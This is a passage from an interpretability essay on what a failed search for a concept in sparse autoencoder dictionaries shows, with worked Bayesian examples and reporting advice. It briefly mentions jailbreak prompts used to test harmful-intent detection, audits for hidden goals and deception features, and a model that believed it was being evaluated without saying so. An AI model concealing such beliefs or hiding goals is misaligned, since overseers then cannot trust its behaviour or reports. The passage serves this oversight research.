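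Another option is to train the dictionary on text where the concept is common, which seems to have helped in the auditing game. It helped less at Google DeepMind, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards. A probe on the raw activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even with unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier using a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on new kinds of request. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap, and adding the probe's training prompts to that data made no significant difference.

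Whether this case refutes the premise depends on what it means for a model to represent a concept. The team suggests that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. If so, the probe combines many other concepts, and the dictionary should not have a latent for harmful intent. Alternatively, the model may have the concept and the SAE failed to learn it. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on new kinds of request, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information, but that fits both explanations.

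A search can also miss a concept that is spread across several latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers concepts that lie along curved surfaces in activation space, called manifolds. Time of day, for instance, might form a loop, with each latent covering a few hours and none representing time of day as a whole. A second dictionary might divide the loop at different hours. The paper suggests that many negative findings about SAEs come from expecting one direction per concept. This could well explain some empty searches, but it could be offered as an explanation for any of them, so a searcher who relies on it should find the group of latents and show that together they track the concept.

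In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable and that the field misread early evidence to the contrary. If so, a concept missing from the dictionary might still be easy to find among the neurons.

### Whether the search ranks it high enough

In the auditing game, some rankings missed latents that others found in the same dictionary, which are clear counterexamples to the premise about ranking. Researchers who think better selection can make dictionaries useful find such failures encouraging. Arad and colleagues attribute part of SAEs' poor record in steering to an unprincipled choice of latents. When they kept only latents with high output scores, the words a latent promotes appeared about twice as often in the steered text. Removing the same number of latents at random brought no significant improvement,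 so the score does help to select useful latents. However, the team used the same 20 words per latent to compute the output score and to measure success, so some of the agreement between the two is built in. Still, this result and the neighbour method of Liu and colleagues are reasons to distrust an empty search that used a single simple ranking.

A searcher can sometimes avoid ranking latents. If a dictionary counts as containing a concept when some latent has an F1 score of at least 0.8 on 200 labelled texts, a program can calculate the score of every latent. The searcher can then report that none of 65,536 latents reached 0.8 on those texts, without making a shortlist or relying on anyone to recognise a match. Differences in wording between texts with and without the concept spoil many contrast sets, but they do less harm here because they mostly raise the scores of unrelated latents,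 which can't produce a false claim of absence.

The scan can still be wrong if the texts are mislabelled, if averaging over tokens hides a brief activation, or if the texts don't activate the right latent. It also covers only the single-latent test. Tests that change the model's behaviour usually take too much computation to run on every latent, so they still need a shortlist.

### Whether the inspector recognises it

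Recognizing a latent that matches the searched concept can take a lot of work. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on a Python program in which someone had misspelled a variable as "rihgt". An inspector who saw only this example could reasonably call it a latent for typos, and someone searching for "bugs in code" might then reject it.

To test whether the latent responded to typos, the team put the same misspelling in ordinary English, and the latent was inactive. It was active on similar bugs in two other programming languages, on division by zero, and on invalid inputs to a function. When the team amplified the latent on a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they strongly suppressed it on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug.

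These tests are a good reply to the objection that inspectors overlook the right latent, since each test takes only another prompt or two. But researchers run them on latents that already look promising. Someone with 200 latents to inspect will probably reject most of them after reading a few examples. Testing latents one at a time also won't help if they make sense only as a group.

Inspectors can also make the opposite mistake and recognise a concept that isn't there. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose latents' directions or activation patterns stayed at or near random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 on a standard interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. A clearly labelled latent may therefore be weak evidence of what the SAE learned from the model.

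### What an empty search does to the odds

None of the three generalisations always holds, so we can give each one a probability. Suppose the dictionary contains 80 percent of the concepts the model represents, the search puts 60 percent of those on the shortlist, and the inspector recognises 80 percent of the shortlisted concepts. Suppose also that the inspector never accepts a false match. These rates are invented, but none is especially pessimistic.

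If the model represents the concept, the search finds it with probability 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384, so it comes back empty with probability 0.616. If the model doesn't represent the concept, the search always comes back empty. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the concept is present despite an empty search:

P(present | empty) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the concept is present, before the search, and r is the chance of finding it if it is. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.384, the result is 0.308/0.808, or 0.38. An empty search therefore moves the odds from even to about five to three against the concept being present, which is hardly enough to conclude that the model lacks it.

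A more modest claim is only that the dictionary lacks the concept. For this claim, only the ranking and the inspector can fail, so the recall is r = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the probability that the dictionary contains the concept is one half before the search, it is 0.34 after an empty search. A second, independent search with the same recall lowers it to 0.21 if it is also empty, because both searches would miss a contained concept with probability 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.27.

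Whether the searches are independent makes a big difference here. Suppose both use the same automated labels, which bring up the right latent for 60 percent of the contained concepts. Both searches fail on the other 40 percent. When the labels do bring up the right latent, each inspector recognises it 80 percent of the time, independently of the other. Each search still has a recall of 48 percent, but the probability that both miss a contained concept is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.424.

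| Searches that found nothing | Probability that the dictionary contains the concept |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 |
| One | 0.34 |
| Two, independent | 0.21 |
| Two, using the same labels | 0.30 |
| Any number, using the same labels | At least 0.29 |

The second search is much less informative if it uses the same labels, and no number of further searches of those labels can bring the probability below 0.29. An auditor might try "deception", then "dishonesty", then "manipulation", as in the Secret Hitler experiment. New keywords can find a latent whose label is worded differently, but not one whose label describes the wrong subject. A contrast set or attribution would be a better second search because neither ranks latents by their labels, provided the inspector doesn't then reject the right latent because of its label.

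Claims about the model have a similar limit. Even if a perfect search of this dictionary found nothing, there would still be a probability of 0.17 that the model represents the concept, because the dictionary lacks a fifth of the concepts in the model. Reducing that probability requires another dictionary or another method.

The starting probability also matters. If an auditor is already 90 percent sure that the model represents the concept, perhaps because of how it behaves, the empty search lowers this only to 85 percent. For the London boroughs, the model's answers had already shown that it represented the concept before anyone searched the dictionary.

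Suppose the inspector makes false matches, accepting an unrelated latent 20 percent of the time when they haven't recognised the right one. This makes empty searches rarer by the same proportion whether or not the model represents the concept, so the probability that it does is still 0.38 after an empty search. But a successful search now raises that probability to 0.72 instead of 1.

### Whether dictionaries are the right tool for the question

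Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs are good at discovering concepts nobody had thought of and less good at acting on concepts chosen in advance. The negative results they discuss come from attempts to detect, steer toward or remove a named concept. In one of the positive results, researchers looked for what makes news headlines popular by picking the latents that predicted engagement and turning the latents' labels into hypotheses.

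Their explanation is that researchers can correct mistakes during discovery. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract more readers, the researcher can check this against the headlines themselves, even if the latent is inactive on some headlines about protests. In detection or steering, an unreliable latent does direct harm.

An empty search for a named concept falls on the less favourable side of this division, and it is even harder to correct because there is no candidate to check. In one of the positive examples, researchers found a "rabbit" latent already active after a model had written the first line of a rhyming couplet, and the next line ended with "rabbit". They took this as a sign that the model plans its rhymes, and confirmed it by intervening on the model. If they had found no such latent, they could not have concluded that the model improvises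 its rhymes.

The division may be too simple, since Peng, Movva and colleagues based it on a few studies and acknowledge that better methods could make SAEs more competitive on known concepts. The auditing game is also hard to place on either side of it, because the winning researcher did not know the hidden goal but started from a suspicion about concerning behaviour.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind were more pessimistic. They gave SAE work a lower priority because of their own results on harmful intent, similar failures elsewhere and a lack of convincing cases in which SAEs beat simpler methods. They were also unsure whether a model has a set of "true concepts" for a dictionary to capture. If it doesn't, there may be no definite answer to whether the model contains a given concept. By December 2025, the team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from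 ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly.

Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help with exploring mysterious failures, and had used them to find accidental differences in their own data, such as different formatting in harmful and harmless prompts. They also warned that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. Their decision was about where to spend research time, and it gives little reason to treat any single empty search as evidence that a concept is absent.

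Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to fully decompose models, a shift Lindsey attributes partly to the needs of present-day safety work. This matters for the hope of 2022, because claiming that no feature for deception exists requires a nearly complete list of features. Meanwhile, the need for such claims has grown. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what a model writes.

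The team now also investigates the causes of particular incidents, which is an easier setting for a search. The behaviour has already happened, so something in the model must have produced it, and an empty search shows only that the team hasn't found the cause yet.

Describing activations in words doesn't require a list of latents, so a concept can't be missed because its latent ranked too low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. However, the method's training rewards descriptions only for helping to reconstruct the activations, not explicitly for being faithful. A description that doesn't mention deception therefore doesn't prove that deception is absent either.

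### What to report when a search fails

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, argues that failing to find a clean SAE feature doesn't prove that the model lacks the corresponding variable, because the layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or data may be wrong. It adds that negative results are most informative when researchers state the search procedure and metrics precisely.

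*Look Before You Steer* (2026) is a good example of a precisely stated procedure, though its aim is to predict which latents steer well. The researchers score each latent by the share of task prompts on which it is active minus the share of neutral prompts on which it is active, counting it as active if it responds to any token. They keep the top 300 latents and discard those that change the model's output probabilities by less than 0.01 in total. From these details, a reader can work out that the procedure would miss a latent that is active on every prompt but much more strongly on task prompts, because its score is zero. It would also miss any latent ranked below 300th, because the researchers never test whether it steers.

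In the same paper, some latents did not respond even at the greatest steering strength the researchers tried, including 46 percent of those at one layer. The researchers recorded these latents as needing more than the maximum strength, rather than as having no effect. From an empty search, one can similarly conclude that the right latent, if there is one, either ranked below the shortlist or was on it and went unrecognised.

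The table shows what a report on a failed search for non-apologies might include.

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | 65,536 latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, trained on web text |
| Test of containment | Amplifying a single latent makes the model's apologies more evasive |
| Ranking | Difference in average maximum activation between the two groups of texts |
| Texts | 100 evasive company statements in English, each with a rewritten version that admits fault |
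| Shortlist | The top 50 latents, each amplified at three strengths, with a language model grading 20 answers at each strength |
| Measured recall | The same procedure found 12 of 20 abstract concepts known to be in the dictionary |
| Scope of the claim | None of the 50 latents made apologies more evasive at the strengths tested |

If recall is 60 percent and the odds were even beforehand, an empty search lowers the probability that this dictionary contains a suitable latent to 29 percent. Because the panel had only 20 concepts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent, which would put the probability between 16 and 39 percent. The estimate applies only to single latents in this dictionary that pass the steering test, not to groups of latents, other layers or the model as a whole.
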